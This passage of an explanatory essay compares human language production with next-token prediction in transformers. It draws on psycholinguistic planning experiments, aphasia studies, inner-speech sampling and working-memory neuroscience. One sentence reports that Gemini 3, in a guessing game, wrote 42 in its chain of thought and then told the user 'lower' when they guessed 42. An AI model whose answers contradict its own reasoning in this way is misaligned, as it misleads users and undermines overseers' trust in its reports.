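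By the end of the exchange, Lunt agreed that each layer can read the previous layer's outputs at all earlier tokens, and said he was really talking about computation that the model repeats unnecessarily, not "true information loss". Neal agreed that the values inside a feed-forward network are not directly available later. One commenter complained that Lunt had retreated a long way from "completely wiped", which seems fair. Lunt said that his main objections were to the network's shallowness and lack of recurrence, and that these did not depend on the point about working memory. He was right about recurrence, because the lack of recurrence amounts to the upward-only limit.

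They still differed over how much the loss inside the feed-forward networks matters. Lunt had imagined an output 1,000 times smaller than the widest part of the network, but in Llama 3 70B it is 3.5 times smaller. Neal thought the loss might not matter much, since each of these networks is only a layer or two deep and the model can redo the calculation from the same inputs. However, the model can do this only if a later layer has learned the same calculation, and Lunt allowed that the problem might be large or small depending on the design. The commenter who called the inner values "gears" gave a better answer. Even the next layer in the same forward pass can't access these values, so the loss would be the same in a model that only ever produced one token and has no special connection with what persists between tokens.

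Lunt is right that a model may well reach the same conclusion at one token after another because its lower layers cannot read the conclusion it reached before. This repetition takes no extra time, since every layer runs in full at every token, but it uses capacity that could have been used for something new. Nobody in the exchange had a figure for how much capacity.

Neal also conceded that models might not attend very well to their earlier states, and Lunt said he didn't know whether they do. The equations don't show whether they do either. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that a model could sometimes detect a concept that they had planted only in its stored vectors, so models make at least some use of them. But a model may not use what it can read, even when it is written in plain text. In a guessing game that Mozer and colleagues reproduce, Gemini 3 chose the number 42 and wrote it in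 its chain of thought, but replied "lower" when the user guessed 42.

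## The view that people also produce language word by word

The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz questions whether people hold a thought in mind while looking for the words, an assumption that neither Lunt nor his critics challenged in their disagreement about models. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), he writes that people begin sentences "without knowing how they will end" and backtrack when a sentence stops working. If he is right, the usual contrast between people and language models is wrong about people, even if it is right about models.

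### A language system beside a feeling mind

Barenholtz thinks that people have two kinds of intelligence. One senses, feels and acts, as an animal's does. The other is language, which he says, in a reply to a reader of his newsletter, "is also an LLM" that generates each word from the words before it. The two interact, since people can talk about what they see. In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*, a conversation with the biologist Michael Levin, Barenholtz compares seeing Levin and saying his name to prompting a model with an image. In his view, perception supplies the prompt, and language continues from it by "its own logic".

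Barenholtz's main reason is the success of language models. They can learn from text alone, with no experience of colours or distances, and still hold a conversation, so the patterns in text must be enough to generate more text. He argues that if people used some other method, such as applying rules of grammar to a picture of the world, it would be extremely surprising to find such patterns in what they write. *Memory Isn't Real*, an unsigned essay with a similar thesis, also appeals to Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation. Its author once answered a relative's question about the death penalty with a long, detailed argument, then realized they had hardly thought about the subject before. The essay suggests that the opinion did not exist before the author gave the answer.

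Tide prediction illustrates the flaw in the argument from success. A program could predict tide heights from a long record of earlier ones, with no information about the moon, but the moon would still be the reason the record is so regular. Similarly, text may be predictable because the people who wrote it had something to say. In a comment on Barenholtz's 2026 essay, John Bishop makes a related objection on behalf of the linguist Roy Harris, that language models reveal the structure of an archive and not of language itself.

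Barenholtz himself also weakens the argument when he tells Levin that a system could exploit the patterns in text by diffusion, which produces many tokens at once. If the same patterns support both methods, they can't show which one people use. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2025) rejects both the view that language models teach us nothing about human language and the view that they make linguistic theory unnecessary. That middle position fits here, because the models remove an old reason for thinking that word-by-word generation could never produce good prose but leave open whether people produce language that way.

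A simpler weakness of the death-penalty story is that the author may have formed the opinion on the spot and still have known, at the start of each sentence, what point to make.

### Effects that people and models share

Barenholtz also relies on experiments with people. Unpredictable words take more effort to process, and readers stumble over garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which means that a horse somebody raced past the barn fell. Readers take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell". Both effects show that people interpret a sentence as it comes in. But listeners have to do this because they haven't heard the rest yet, even if the speaker knew from the start how the sentence would end.

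Agreement attraction is better evidence, because it also occurs in speech. Someone who says "the key to the cabinets are missing" has made the verb agree with the nearby plural "cabinets" instead of with "key". So the words just spoken can affect the next one, even when the result is ungrammatical. But the error affects only the choice between "is" and "are", and the speaker presumably knew from the start that a key was missing.

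The philosopher Chandra Sripada discussed a longer list of shared effects with the physicist Sean Carroll in *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026). People who hear a list of words recall the first and last ones best, and recalling one word tends to bring the following word to mind. Language models show the same pattern with lists in their prompts. Sripada warns that counting similarities in behaviour won't settle whether the mechanisms match. But psychologists partly understand what causes these effects in people, and he thinks effects this specific point to similar causes in models.

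The list effect shows how that inference can fail. A person who leaves out the middle words of a list may have forgotten them, but a transformer still has access to every word, so if it neglects the middle ones, the cause must be how it uses them.

### How a system learned and how it runs

Scott Alexander makes a different argument for the likeness in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He thinks that people who dismiss AI as "just" a next-token predictor are confusing levels. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either. At the next level down, learning, the theory of predictive coding holds that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will deliver next and adjusts its connections to predict better. On this account, a child learns addition partly by predicting the teacher's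 next word after "three plus three is". Alexander considers this a very close analogue of training a language model. In his view, prediction describes how both people and models learn, but not what either is thinking.

Alexander's best example is a study in which Anthropic researchers examined how the model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a plain case of next-token prediction. As he understands the result, the model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a helix in six-dimensional space, and compares it with the expected line length by a kind of rotation. This process is very different from looking up which word usually follows which.

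The argument works well against inferring from the training objective that a model cannot think, but it also blocks the opposite inference. If the objective reveals so little about the mechanism, two systems with the same objective may work very differently inside, as Fan and colleagues' transformer and LSTM did. Alexander accepts that people and AIs will differ in their algorithms and that some of the differences might be important, and Lunt's complaint is about one such difference.

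"Next-token predictor" can also describe how a model runs, but the argument is weaker when the term is used that way. The loop that feeds each drawn token back into the model would be the same however the developers had trained it. Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain processes and learns from its senses, and it gives no reason to think that a person has to put an idea into a word before building on it. Barenholtz disagrees with predictive coding as usually understood. He thinks the brain generates its next useful output rather than guessing the next input, so the two defenders of the likeness disagree about what people share with language models.

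### Why listening has to be quick

A theory of human memory gives the claim about people firmer support. According to Glaser (2016), in *'Now-or-never bottleneck' explains language acquisition*, listeners lose much of the acoustic information in speech within 50 milliseconds and nearly all of it within 100, and new sounds overwrite whatever remains. Christiansen and Chater (2015), in *The Now-or-Never bottleneck*, conclude that the brain must recode speech at once, turning sounds into syllables, syllables into words and words into phrases, and finishing each stage before more input arrives. It must also use every available clue to get ambiguous words right the first time, because it cannot go back to the original sound. At least one of the 28 commentaries the journal published on the article disputed that listeners forget perceptual detail so quickly.

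If the theory is roughly right, people process language in smaller pieces than they notice. Like a transformer, they take in language in order. But a transformer loses nothing from its context and could, in principle, work everything out again from the text at every token. A listener can't, so whatever they understood from the start of a sentence has to last, in its recoded form, until the end. The bottleneck is therefore a reason to expect people to depend more than a transformer does on a state they carry forward.

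The theory is also mainly about listening. Glaser reports that the order of operations is reversed when people speak, so the speaker starts with something abstract and turns it into phrases, then words, then sounds. Even in this theory, then, some content comes before the words, though that content might be a whole argument or only the next phrase.

*Diverging neural dynamics for syntactic structure building in naturalistic speaking and listening*, a brain study from 2024, compared two models of when speakers build the structure of a sentence. In one, they build the part that belongs to each word while saying the word before it, and in the other they work in larger chunks. The researchers concluded that the process is highly incremental. This supports Barenholtz's view as far as grammar goes, but a speaker could assemble a sentence one word ahead while already knowing what it was meant to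 convey.

### Whether people think in language

If people do much of their thinking in words, a model that passes its conclusions forward as text would be doing something similar. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild (2024) develops this idea in *Language and Thought*. He observes that the only AI systems with strong reasoning across many subjects are those that learned from large amounts of language, while systems that play Go or recognize faces stay narrow. He attributes this to language leaving out most of the detail. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, and a 15-second video of the theft about 12 million. Having so much less to keep track of makes it feasible to work out what follows.

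The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that speech needs compression because mouths are slow, whereas "thick cables" inside the head can carry a thought in full. Rothschild replies that compression may help inside the head too, since it is hard to draw conclusions from a mass of detail. This also answers Lunt, who treated the narrowness of a single word as pure loss. Some of what a word leaves out would only have got in the way, but Lunt's imaginary problem-solver also lost half-formed ideas worth keeping.

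Rothschild regards language models as a "possibility proof" that learning from text alone can produce general reasoning, and cautiously suggests that language might have done something similar for human minds. But the models are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, start with much less innate structure, and lack people's non-linguistic abilities. Infants and animals reason about objects, causes and other agents without any words. Symbols do seem to matter for exact numbers, since people apparently need a counting system to grasp what it means to have four or five of something. Rothschild thinks language makes some inferences much easier, which is compatible with the finding he cites that no tested form of thought requires it.

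Even if language plays a large role in thought, it does not follow that people speak without knowing what they will say. Someone can rehearse a whole sentence silently before saying it aloud, so a thought can be in words and still come before speech. Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter on AI and the mind, likens all deliberate thinking to chain of thought, with intermediate results going back into a "context window". But people's intermediate results need not be words. In a postscript to *LLMs are Doing What We Do. Maybe That's A Problem. Maybe not* (2025), Barenholtz acknowledged that people solve puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi with visual imagination or pen and paper.

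### What would count for or against Barenholtz

Barenholtz told his readers that he was trying to devise "killer experiments", and his claim about words does suggest one. Let $w_1,\dots,w_t$ be the words a person has said so far, $s$ the situation, including what they can see and hear, and $b_t$ the state of their brain. The speaker has probably already chosen the next word, so treat $w_{t+1}$ as known too. If each later word depends only on the situation and the words before it, then for every word further ahead ($k\ge 2$),

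$$P(w_{t+k}\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t+1},s,b_t)=P(w_{t+k}\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t+1},s)$$

On Barenholtz's view, the brain state adds nothing. To test this, researchers would need many occasions on which the same person, in the same situation, began with the same words and then went on differently. It would count against his view if brain activity during the shared opening regularly differed according to the ending, and for it if sensitive recordings found no such difference. Interrupting speakers to ask how their sentences were going to end would be easier but less convincing, because they might make up the ending when asked.

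The backtracking he mentions is weak evidence for or against this view. Language models generate word by word yet rarely abandon a sentence halfway, and a speaker with a clear plan can still choose an opening that doesn't lead to what they planned to say.

If the brain recordings go against him, he could say that the feeling mind had prompted the language system with the ending. This is plausible for a prompt such as the sight of a friend. But a prompt that contained the point of the whole sentence, and kept steering the words until the speaker had made it, would be hard to distinguish from a preverbal message, the content that a speaker intends to express before choosing words. Evidence for such messages would then either refute the claim that language runs by its own logic or leave that claim with little content. His broader view that all cognition is autoregressive could survive, since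 a wordless intention might be one more step in a sequence, but this also makes the view much harder to test.

Barenholtz also does not think that only words carry forward in people. He says that a person's context fades with distance, whereas a language model can retain a very long one perfectly. *LLMs and the Brain*, the abstract of a lecture he gave in 2025, relates how transformers work to residual activation and recurrent loops in the cortex. Such lingering and circulating activity is a form of persistence, and Lunt found that transformers lack recurrence.

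## Whether people have the thought before the words

Psychologists have studied how people get from an idea to a sentence since the late 1960s, so there is a good deal of evidence on Barenholtz's claim that speakers start without knowing how they will finish. Early researchers collected slips of the tongue, and later ones timed speakers, tracked their eyes and recorded their brain activity. Most researchers use some version of the account in psycholinguist Willem Levelt's 1989 book *Speaking*, in which people have something to express before they choose words.

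### From message to movement

On Levelt's account, someone who sees bees stinging a man and wants to say so first forms a preverbal message. It represents the bees, the man, the stinging, and who is stinging whom. The message has no word order, so the speaker could express it as "Bees are stinging a man" or "A man is being stung by bees". A message usually holds only enough for one sentence. Someone who wants to persuade a friend to see a film may have in mind its good reviews, its lead actor and the fact that it is only showing this week, but they turn these points into messages one or two at a time.

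The speaker then retrieves each word's lemma, an entry in the mental dictionary that links the word's meaning to its grammar but doesn't include its sound. They give the lemmas grammatical roles, such as subject and object, and put them in order. Then they retrieve the sounds, group them into syllables and turn the syllables into movements of the tongue, lips and larynx. *Spoken word production* (Levelt, 2001) traces these steps for a single word, from focusing on a concept to the start of articulation.

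In fluent speech, the steps for producing different words have to overlap. Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer (1999), in *A theory of lexical access in speech production*, give the rate of conversation as two or three words per second, or 330 to 500 milliseconds per word. They say people can start to name a clear picture within 600 milliseconds. Recognizing a familiar object takes less than 150 milliseconds of that, and finding and preparing the word takes most of the rest. A speaker who finished each word before preparing the next would leave gaps of nearly half a second.

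### Slips and missing words

Someone who means to say "give the banana to the baby" may say "give the baby to the banana". As Meyer (1996) explains in *Lexical Access in Phrase and Sentence Production*, words that swap places usually belong to the same grammatical class and often come from different phrases. When people swap sounds instead, as in "get my care hut" for "get my hair cut", the words are usually close together and often differ in class. Speakers seem to choose words up to a clause ahead, but assemble sounds only a word or two ahead.

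The banana slip is hard to explain if each word simply follows from the words before it. Barenholtz could say that the speaker had both the baby and the banana in view and named the wrong one. But after "give the baby", a system that continued from its own words could easily have recovered with "the banana", which makes sense. The speaker instead said "to the banana", as though the sentence already had a slot at the end and only one noun left to fill it. In another recorded slip, "I'm not in the read for mooding", the speaker swapped "mood" and "read" but left "-ing" in place, which also suggests that the grammatical frame existed before the words were put into it. Slips occur only about once in every thousand words, so they are better evidence of what speakers can do than of what they usually do.

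In the tip-of-the-tongue state, people are sure they know a word but cannot produce it. This happens most often with names and uncommon words, for instance when someone tries to remember who directed the film *Pink Flamingos*. They may know the first sound or the number of syllables. Italian speakers who cannot find *penna*, the word for "pen", usually know that it is feminine, so they have picked out the word and its grammar without most of its sound. Telling people more about the meaning hardly helps them find the word, but giving them some of its sounds helps a lot. This state is probably the clearest everyday case of having a thought without the word for it, because speakers who are stuck still know what they are looking for and can reject a wrong suggestion.

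### How many words are ready at the start

Meyer measured how far ahead speakers prepare their words by making particular words easier or harder to find. Dutch speakers saw pictures of two objects and named them, either in a phrase ("the arrow and the bag") or in a sentence ("the arrow is next to the bag"). At the same time, they heard another word. A word close in meaning to one of the objects, as "suitcase" is to "bag", competes with the right word and delays its selection. A word that sounds similar makes the sounds of the right word easier to retrieve. If speakers have not yet begun to look for "bag" when they start saying "the arrow", hearing a word related to "bag" should not change when they start.

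Speakers started later when the words were related in meaning to either object. They started sooner with similar-sounding words only when those words resembled the name of the first object. Meyer concluded that speakers had selected both nouns before they started speaking, but had retrieved the sounds of only the first.

Smith and Wheeldon found a similar difference with a variant of the same method. Two nouns with related meanings interfered with each other even when they were in different phrases, while two nouns that sounded alike helped each other only within a phrase. This suggests that speakers can sometimes prepare sounds a little further ahead than Meyer found, though still not as far ahead as meanings. Smith and Wheeldon also argue that speakers do not process words strictly one after another, because information about one word affects the retrieval of the next.

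The grammar of a sentence's opening also affects how long people take to start speaking. In an older experiment that Meyer describes, Levelt and Maassen had people report the movements of shapes on a screen. People took longer to start "the triangle and the circle go up" than "the triangle goes up and the circle goes up", although the second sentence is longer. They argued that the speaker has to select both nouns before starting the first sentence because its opening phrase contains both.

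How far ahead people plan also depends on how hurried they are. Ferreira and Swets (2002), in *How Incremental Is Language Production*, asked 96 students to add pairs of two-digit numbers and say the result. Some gave only the sum, some said it at the start of a sentence ("Forty-three is the answer"), and some at the end ("The answer is forty-three"). Students who said the sum last could have started at once and done the arithmetic while saying "the answer is", but they didn't. On problems with nothing to carry, all three groups took about 2.3 seconds to begin, and harder sums delayed them all equally.

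Part of the reason may be that the problem vanished from the screen as soon as the student spoke, so anyone who started early had to finish from memory. In a second experiment, with 50 students, Ferreira and Swets left the problem on the screen and added a shrinking bar that ended in a loud beep after two to four seconds. All of these students had to put the sum last. On the same problems, they now began after 0.63 seconds on average and were right just as often. They took about 0.75 seconds to say "the answer is", compared with about 0.46 seconds in the first experiment, and longer when the sum was hard, so they were evidently still calculating as they spoke.

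Ferreira and Swets stress that the students still did some planning despite the rush, because a harder units column delayed the start of their speech by 26 milliseconds. That delay is small compared with the time they had left. They did not reach the number until about 1.4 seconds after the problem appeared, so they may well have done most of the arithmetic after they started talking. If so, they began a sentence without knowing its last word, much as Barenholtz says people do. But they knew that the word would be a number and which problem it would solve.

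### Where speakers look before they speak

Griffin and Bock (2000), in *What the eyes say about speaking*, tracked people's eyes while they described pictures of simple events. At first, the speakers' eyes moved much like those of people who only had to work out what was happening. Griffin and Bock inferred that speakers quickly grasp the event and use that understanding to choose the subject of their sentence, instead of starting with whatever stands out most. After that, speakers looked at each thing less than a second before naming it. Someone saying "A man is being stung by bees" looks at the man before saying "a man" and then at the bees while saying "is being stung by".

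*Minding the clock* (Bock et al., 2003) found a similar pattern when people looked at clocks and told the time. Within about 300 milliseconds, speakers connected what they saw with what they were going to say. They then put it into words much more slowly, piece by piece.

A speaker could grasp an event this quickly and still have only a vague idea of the part that comes last. Some researchers think that people may plan even the content in order, so that a speaker thinks of a thief and finds the word "thief", then thinks of stealing, and only then of the painting. Others think that speakers begin with a framework for the whole event. Konopka (2025), in *Scope of Message Planning*, compared these possibilities using pictures, such as one of a tailor cutting a dress. Speakers could say "The tailor is cutting the dress" when the picture had one dress, but when it had two they had to say which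 one, for example "the long dress" or "the dress with sleeves". Because the dress comes last in the English sentence, they could leave planning how to describe it until later.

Yet between 200 and 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared, speakers looked less at the tailor and more at the dress when they would have to say which dress it was. Konopka concluded that early plans include basic information about the last thing in the sentence as well as the first. But speakers did not work everything out at this stage. Among the pictures that needed the most complicated descriptions, speakers looked more at the tailor when the descriptions were longer. Konopka took this as a sign that they noticed the difficulty and put off dealing with it.

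Where people look is an imperfect guide to what they are planning to say. Speakers looked early at a dress with sleeves even when it was the only dress and they had no reason to mention the sleeves, so some of the effect must come from the picture being more interesting. But the complexity of the last item also affected when people started to speak, which is harder to explain by interest in the picture.

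People can begin a sentence before its message is complete. *Processes of incremental message planning during conversation* describes two eye-tracking experiments in which speakers added new information to an unscripted phrase after they had started saying it. For example, someone who has said "the" can still notice that there are two dresses and add "long" before "dress" without starting over.

### The sounds of a word before it begins

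Some patients stay awake while surgeons implant electrodes deep in their brains, and the route can pass through a part of the left prefrontal cortex involved in planning words. In *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) recorded from 272 neurons there in five patients, who spoke 4,263 words in total. In 127 of the neurons, firing during the half-second before a word depended on the speech sounds it contained. Some neurons changed their firing before words with sounds made at the lips, such as "p" and "b", and others before words with sounds made at the back of the mouth, such as "k" and "g".

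A decoder that combined the activity of all the neurons could predict which types of sound a word would contain, scoring 0.75 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The neurons might still have been responding to the previous word, so the researchers repeated the test without words that followed another containing the same sound, and the decoder still scored 0.72. In three patients who also listened to words, mostly different neurons responded to what they heard, so the activity was not just a response to the sound of speech.

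The decoder was best at detecting prefixes and suffixes about 400 milliseconds before the word began, individual sounds about 200 milliseconds before, and syllables about 70 milliseconds before. This fits Levelt's account, in which speakers retrieve the parts of a word, then its sounds, and then arrange the sounds into syllables. The estimates for prefixes and syllables have standard errors of more than 60 milliseconds, so the order is more certain than the exact times. People say two or three words per second, so even the 400-millisecond lead is only about the length of one word. Khanna and colleagues did not test meaning or word order, so their results show that a word's sounds are ready before it begins, but not whether a whole thought is.

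In *Premotor cortex uses a compositional neural geometry to plan words*, Krasa, Kunz and colleagues (2026) studied how far ahead people prepare speech. They recorded brain activity in two participants with speech slurred by ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. The participants heard something to say, waited for a signal, and then tried to say it. While they waited to say a nonsense word, activity in parts of premotor cortex reflected its later consonants as well as its first.

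When there were several words, preparation mostly stopped after the first. One participant heard "clouds", "vanish" and "abruptly" in various orders. In the area with the clearest signal, a decoder scored 0.75 on the first word during the wait, but 0.55 on the second and 0.48 on the third, which is no better than guessing. For this participant, splitting a four-syllable word into two short words with a pause was enough to weaken the signal for the last two syllables during preparation.

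This experiment comes close to the test of Barenholtz's view proposed earlier, because some of the sequences began with the same word and continued differently. The activity varied little with the continuation, which seems to support his view. But the participant had just heard all three words and was about to try to say them, so the later words must have been stored somewhere these electrodes did not pick up. Krasa and colleagues suggest that other regions may be more involved in preparing several words, and warn that people with ALS may plan less far ahead because they pause longer between words.

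### Whether thinking needs language

The planning experiments show that speakers plan meaning before sound, but they don't show that people can think without language. All the speakers had a working language system, which may have helped them understand the pictures. Brain damage provides a stricter test, because a large stroke in the left hemisphere can cause severe aphasia, in which people lose most of their ability to speak and to understand sentences.

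In 2005, Rosemary Varley and her colleagues tested three men with severe problems with grammar. The men had trouble with sentences in which only word order shows who did what to whom. But they could still do arithmetic, including subtraction, where the order of the numbers matters, and expressions with brackets. So they could handle structure in mathematics that they could no longer handle in sentences.

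*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) combines cases like these with brain imaging. To find a person's language network, researchers compare the person's brain activity when reading sentences and when reading strings of made-up words. The areas that respond more to sentences are mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, and they respond to language whether people hear it, read it or produce it. They respond little or not at all when people do mental arithmetic, solve logic problems or work out what someone else believes. Some people with severe aphasia can still reason about causes and other people's beliefs. The paper concludes that language serves mainly for communication and that complex thought does not depend on it.

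This is strong evidence that an adult can reason without a working language system, but much weaker evidence about how adults came to reason so well, since Varley's three men had used language for decades before their injuries. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, is sympathetic to the idea that much understanding and reasoning happens outside the language system, but he thinks language can train and guide the systems that do it.

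Buckner builds on an old disagreement about why young children talk to themselves. Jean Piaget thought they did it because they had not yet learned how conversation works, and that they would grow out of it. Lev Vygotsky thought they were using speech to solve problems, and that this speech would turn into muttering and then into silent inner speech, which adults go on using. In Buckner's example, a child learning to tie shoelaces uses a rhyme about rabbit ears to remember the steps and keep paying attention until the bow is finished. The rhyme doesn't need to contain everything the child knows about laces, because it only has to keep the child's hands and eyes on the right step. Someone could later lose the rhyme because of a stroke and still be able to tie the bow.

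If adults still rely on language in this way, keeping their language system busy should impair some kinds of thinking. Buckner mentions work on spatial reasoning by Linda Hermer-Vazquez and her colleagues, who turned adults around in a rectangular room until they were disoriented and then had them look for a hidden object. One coloured wall distinguished the correct corner from the matching corner opposite. People who had to repeat a recorded passage while searching often failed to use the wall and went to either corner, as young children do. Repeating a rhythm did not have this effect.

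Kristin Ratliff and Nora Newcombe later found that people could use the wall while repeating speech if they had explicit instructions or were in a larger room. A spatial task also interfered at least as much as the verbal one. So language may help people combine the shape of a room with the colour of its walls, but they can evidently do it in other ways.

### What people notice in their own thinking

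Many people say they think in words, and a few say they have no inner voice at all. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed a method for checking such claims against what people experience at particular moments. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random, note what was in their mind just before the beep, and later describe it to a trained interviewer. Heavey and Hurlburt (2008) collected ten moments from each of 30 students. Inner speech occurred in about 26 percent of the moments, and thinking without words, images or other symbols in about 22 percent. In one of Hurlburt's examples of wordless thinking, a woman wonders whether a friend will pick her up in his car or his truck. The question is quite specific, but she reports no words and no picture of either vehicle.

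The students varied widely. Some reported no inner speech in any of their samples, and others reported it in about three quarters. Ten moments per person is a small sample, so luck accounts for some of the zeros. If everyone had inner speech 26 percent of the time, the chance of finding none in ten moments would still be

$$(1-0.26)^{10}\approx 0.05$$

or about one or two students out of 30. But in that case, fewer than one person in 200 would report inner speech seven or more times out of ten. The people at the top of the range probably do talk to themselves more than others.

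Nedergaard and Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little inner speech remembered lists of words less well and had more trouble judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. The groups did not differ in how well they switched between tasks, although earlier research had suggested that people use inner speech to remind themselves what to do next. People with little inner speech may have another way of keeping track of the next task.

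Reports like these can be wrong, just as people sometimes give false reasons for their actions. Someone who reports a wordless thought may have had a brief phrase in mind and forgotten it before writing it down. An interviewer who believes in wordless thinking may also encourage participants to report it. Hurlburt trains participants over several days and asks only about the moment before the beep, which reduces forgetting but not the interviewer's influence. Nedergaard and Lupyan's results give the reports some independent support, because the two groups performed differently. The results do not show that the people with little inner speech think without language, since people can use words without experiencing a voice.

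A thought may begin before inner speech. On Levelt's account, a person who says a sentence silently goes through most of the same stages as one who says it aloud, so the silent sentence also starts from a message formed before the words. People can also have the tip-of-the-tongue experience in the middle of a silent sentence.

### A firm gist and a few words

People have some parts of a sentence ready much earlier than others. In experiments where they describe a simple scene, they usually know who is doing what to whom within three or four tenths of a second of seeing it, well before they speak. By the time they start speaking, they have often chosen the main words of the first phrase and, in short sentences, a noun from a later phrase. They seem to have the sounds of only about one word ready. Barenholtz is right that people rarely have the full wording of a sentence when they begin it,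 but in these experiments they had a good idea of what it would convey.

The gist is less complete than a sentence. It has no fixed word order, it may lack details that the speaker fills in while talking, and in Ferreira and Swets's second experiment it probably lacked the answer itself. But it lasts longer than any of the words, because the speaker still needs it at the end of the sentence, when the first words are already over.

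It is harder to say how settled the gist is in ordinary conversation, because nearly all of these experiments gave speakers the gist as a picture, a clock or a sum. People working out an opinion as they talk have no such prompt. In spontaneous speech, people hesitate or say "um" about once every 20 words, often enough to suggest that some part of what comes next is not ready. A pause alone does not show whether they are looking for a word or still deciding what they think.

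## What continues in the brain between words and in silence

At two or three words per second, a 15-word sentence takes five to eight seconds to say, and the speaker has to keep the gist in mind until the end. Neuroscientists call this ability working memory, and most of what they know about it comes from simpler tasks, in which an animal or a person remembers one thing, such as a place on a screen, for a few seconds. They disagree about whether the neurons involved have to stay active the whole time.

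### Neurons that keep firing

The review *Working Memory in the Service of Executive Control Functions* describes a 1971 experiment in which Joaquin Fuster and Garrett Alexander trained monkeys to remember a visual cue through a delay. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex and a connected part of the thalamus fired faster throughout the delay, even though the cue was gone. Fuster and Alexander suggested that this firing might store the memory.

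Shintaro Funahashi, Charles Bruce and Patricia Goldman-Rakic made the case much stronger in 1989. Their monkeys stared at a central spot while a light flashed briefly at one of eight places around it. After a delay, the monkeys had to look at where the light had been. *Persistent Spiking Activity Underlies Working Memory* (Constantinidis, Funahashi and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 30 percent of the neurons sampled in one part of prefrontal cortex kept firing through the delay, and that most of those fired more for some places than for others. The firing was usually weaker on trials where the monkeys made mistakes.

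When researchers trained monkeys to look somewhere other than where the light had been, most of the neurons still tracked the light's remembered location, which suggests they were not only preparing the eye movement.

The usual explanation is that neurons with similar preferences excite one another, so a hill of activity can sustain itself after the light has disappeared. Such a hill should sometimes drift a little to one side. Recordings support this, since when monkeys looked slightly clockwise of the right place, the activity at the end of the delay had tended to shift clockwise too. On this account, the network constantly regenerates the memory, as a recurrent neural network does, and small errors build up. A transformer's stored vectors cannot drift like this because they never change.

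### Bursts and temporary changes to synapses

Lundqvist, Herman and Miller (2018) object in *Working Memory: Delay Activity, Yes! Persistent Activity? Maybe Not* that virtually all the evidence for persistent firing comes from averages over many trials. If a neuron fires one short burst per trial, at a different moment each time, the average over 50 trials looks like steady firing. *Gamma and Beta Bursts Underlie Working Memory* (2016), an earlier study of monkeys by Lundqvist and colleagues, found brief bursts of fast electrical rhythms when the animals took in an item and when the memory of it became active again.

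If the neurons really do go quiet between bursts, something else must preserve the item. In 2008, Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that the synapses do. When a neuron fires repeatedly, calcium builds up at its outgoing synapses, and for a second or two each new spike releases more transmitter than usual. Let $u$ be the fraction of the available transmitter that a spike releases, $U$ its resting value and $u_0$ its value just after the neuron stops firing. Then

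$$u(t)=U+(u_0-U)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

With $\tau$ at 1.5 seconds, the value in their simulations, about half of the boost remains after one second, 14 percent after three seconds and less than 2 percent after six. While the boost lasts, the neurons that responded to the item form a group with unusually strong connections. A weak input to the whole network can then make only that group fire, which renews the boost. A speaker who used this activity-silent storage to hold the gist of a long sentence would have to refresh it several times before reaching the end.

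Mongillo and Tsodyks have since added a slower kind of strengthening that lasts for tens of seconds. *Synaptic footprints of time in working memory* (Grover and Heintschel, 2026) explains that in this version the first item in a series has the strongest synapses and the last has the weakest, so the synapses record the order as well as the items. Neither version is based on recordings of synapses, which are very hard to get while a monkey is holding something in memory.

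The indirect evidence includes an experiment that Stokes (2015) describes in *'Activity-silent' working memory in prefrontal cortex*. Monkeys had to remember one place while watching another for part of the delay. During the watching task, the firing specific to the remembered place almost disappeared, even on trials the monkeys got right, and it returned when that task ended. Stokes also argues that silent storage would save energy, since the brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, much of it for firing.

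Constantinidis and colleagues reply that only a small minority of neurons fire for any one item, so researchers can easily miss them. They also doubt that synaptic changes alone could explain what people do with working memory, because people can replace its contents within seconds, faster than a synaptic trace can be updated.

### A flash that makes a quiet memory readable

Electrodes detect neurons firing but not the state of their synapses. Stokes suggested detecting that state indirectly, much as sonar reveals the shape of a hidden object by the way it reflects a standard ping. If a memory has changed the connections in a network, the same input should produce a different response depending on what the person remembers.

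In *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*, Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017) recorded 30 people with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through the scalp. Each person saw two striped discs at different angles, and then a cue showed which one the test would be about. About a second later, the same bright, irrelevant image flashed up on every trial. From roughly 150 to 400 milliseconds after the flash, a decoder could read the angle of the cued disc from the brain's response, but not the angle of the disc that people were free to forget. People also did better on trials in which the cued angle was easier to read.

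In a second experiment, 19 people had to remember both discs and knew which one the test would cover first. The angle of the other disc soon became unreadable in the EEG, but the flash made both angles readable. Wolff and colleagues concluded that people had kept the second disc in a silent form.

Barbosa, Lozano-Soldevilla and Compte (2021) reanalysed the same recordings in *Pinging the brain with visual impulses reveals electrically active, not activity-silent, working memories*. Wolff's group had looked for the angle in the raw voltage, whereas Barbosa and colleagues used the strength of the alpha rhythm, at around ten cycles per second, and could read the second disc's angle before the flash. The memory had therefore not been silent in these data. They think the flash may only have made an existing signal clearer, because it reduced the variation from trial to trial. In a simulation of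 silent storage, a flash increased the variation because it reactivated the memory on only some trials. A *Correction* (2022) withdrew part of one figure, which had compared the effect of the flash in different recording sessions, but the alpha result does not depend on it.

They also found that magnetic pulses to the brain, which another group had used in place of a flash, did increase the variation. That fits silent storage, although small differences in the position of the magnetic coil could have the same effect.

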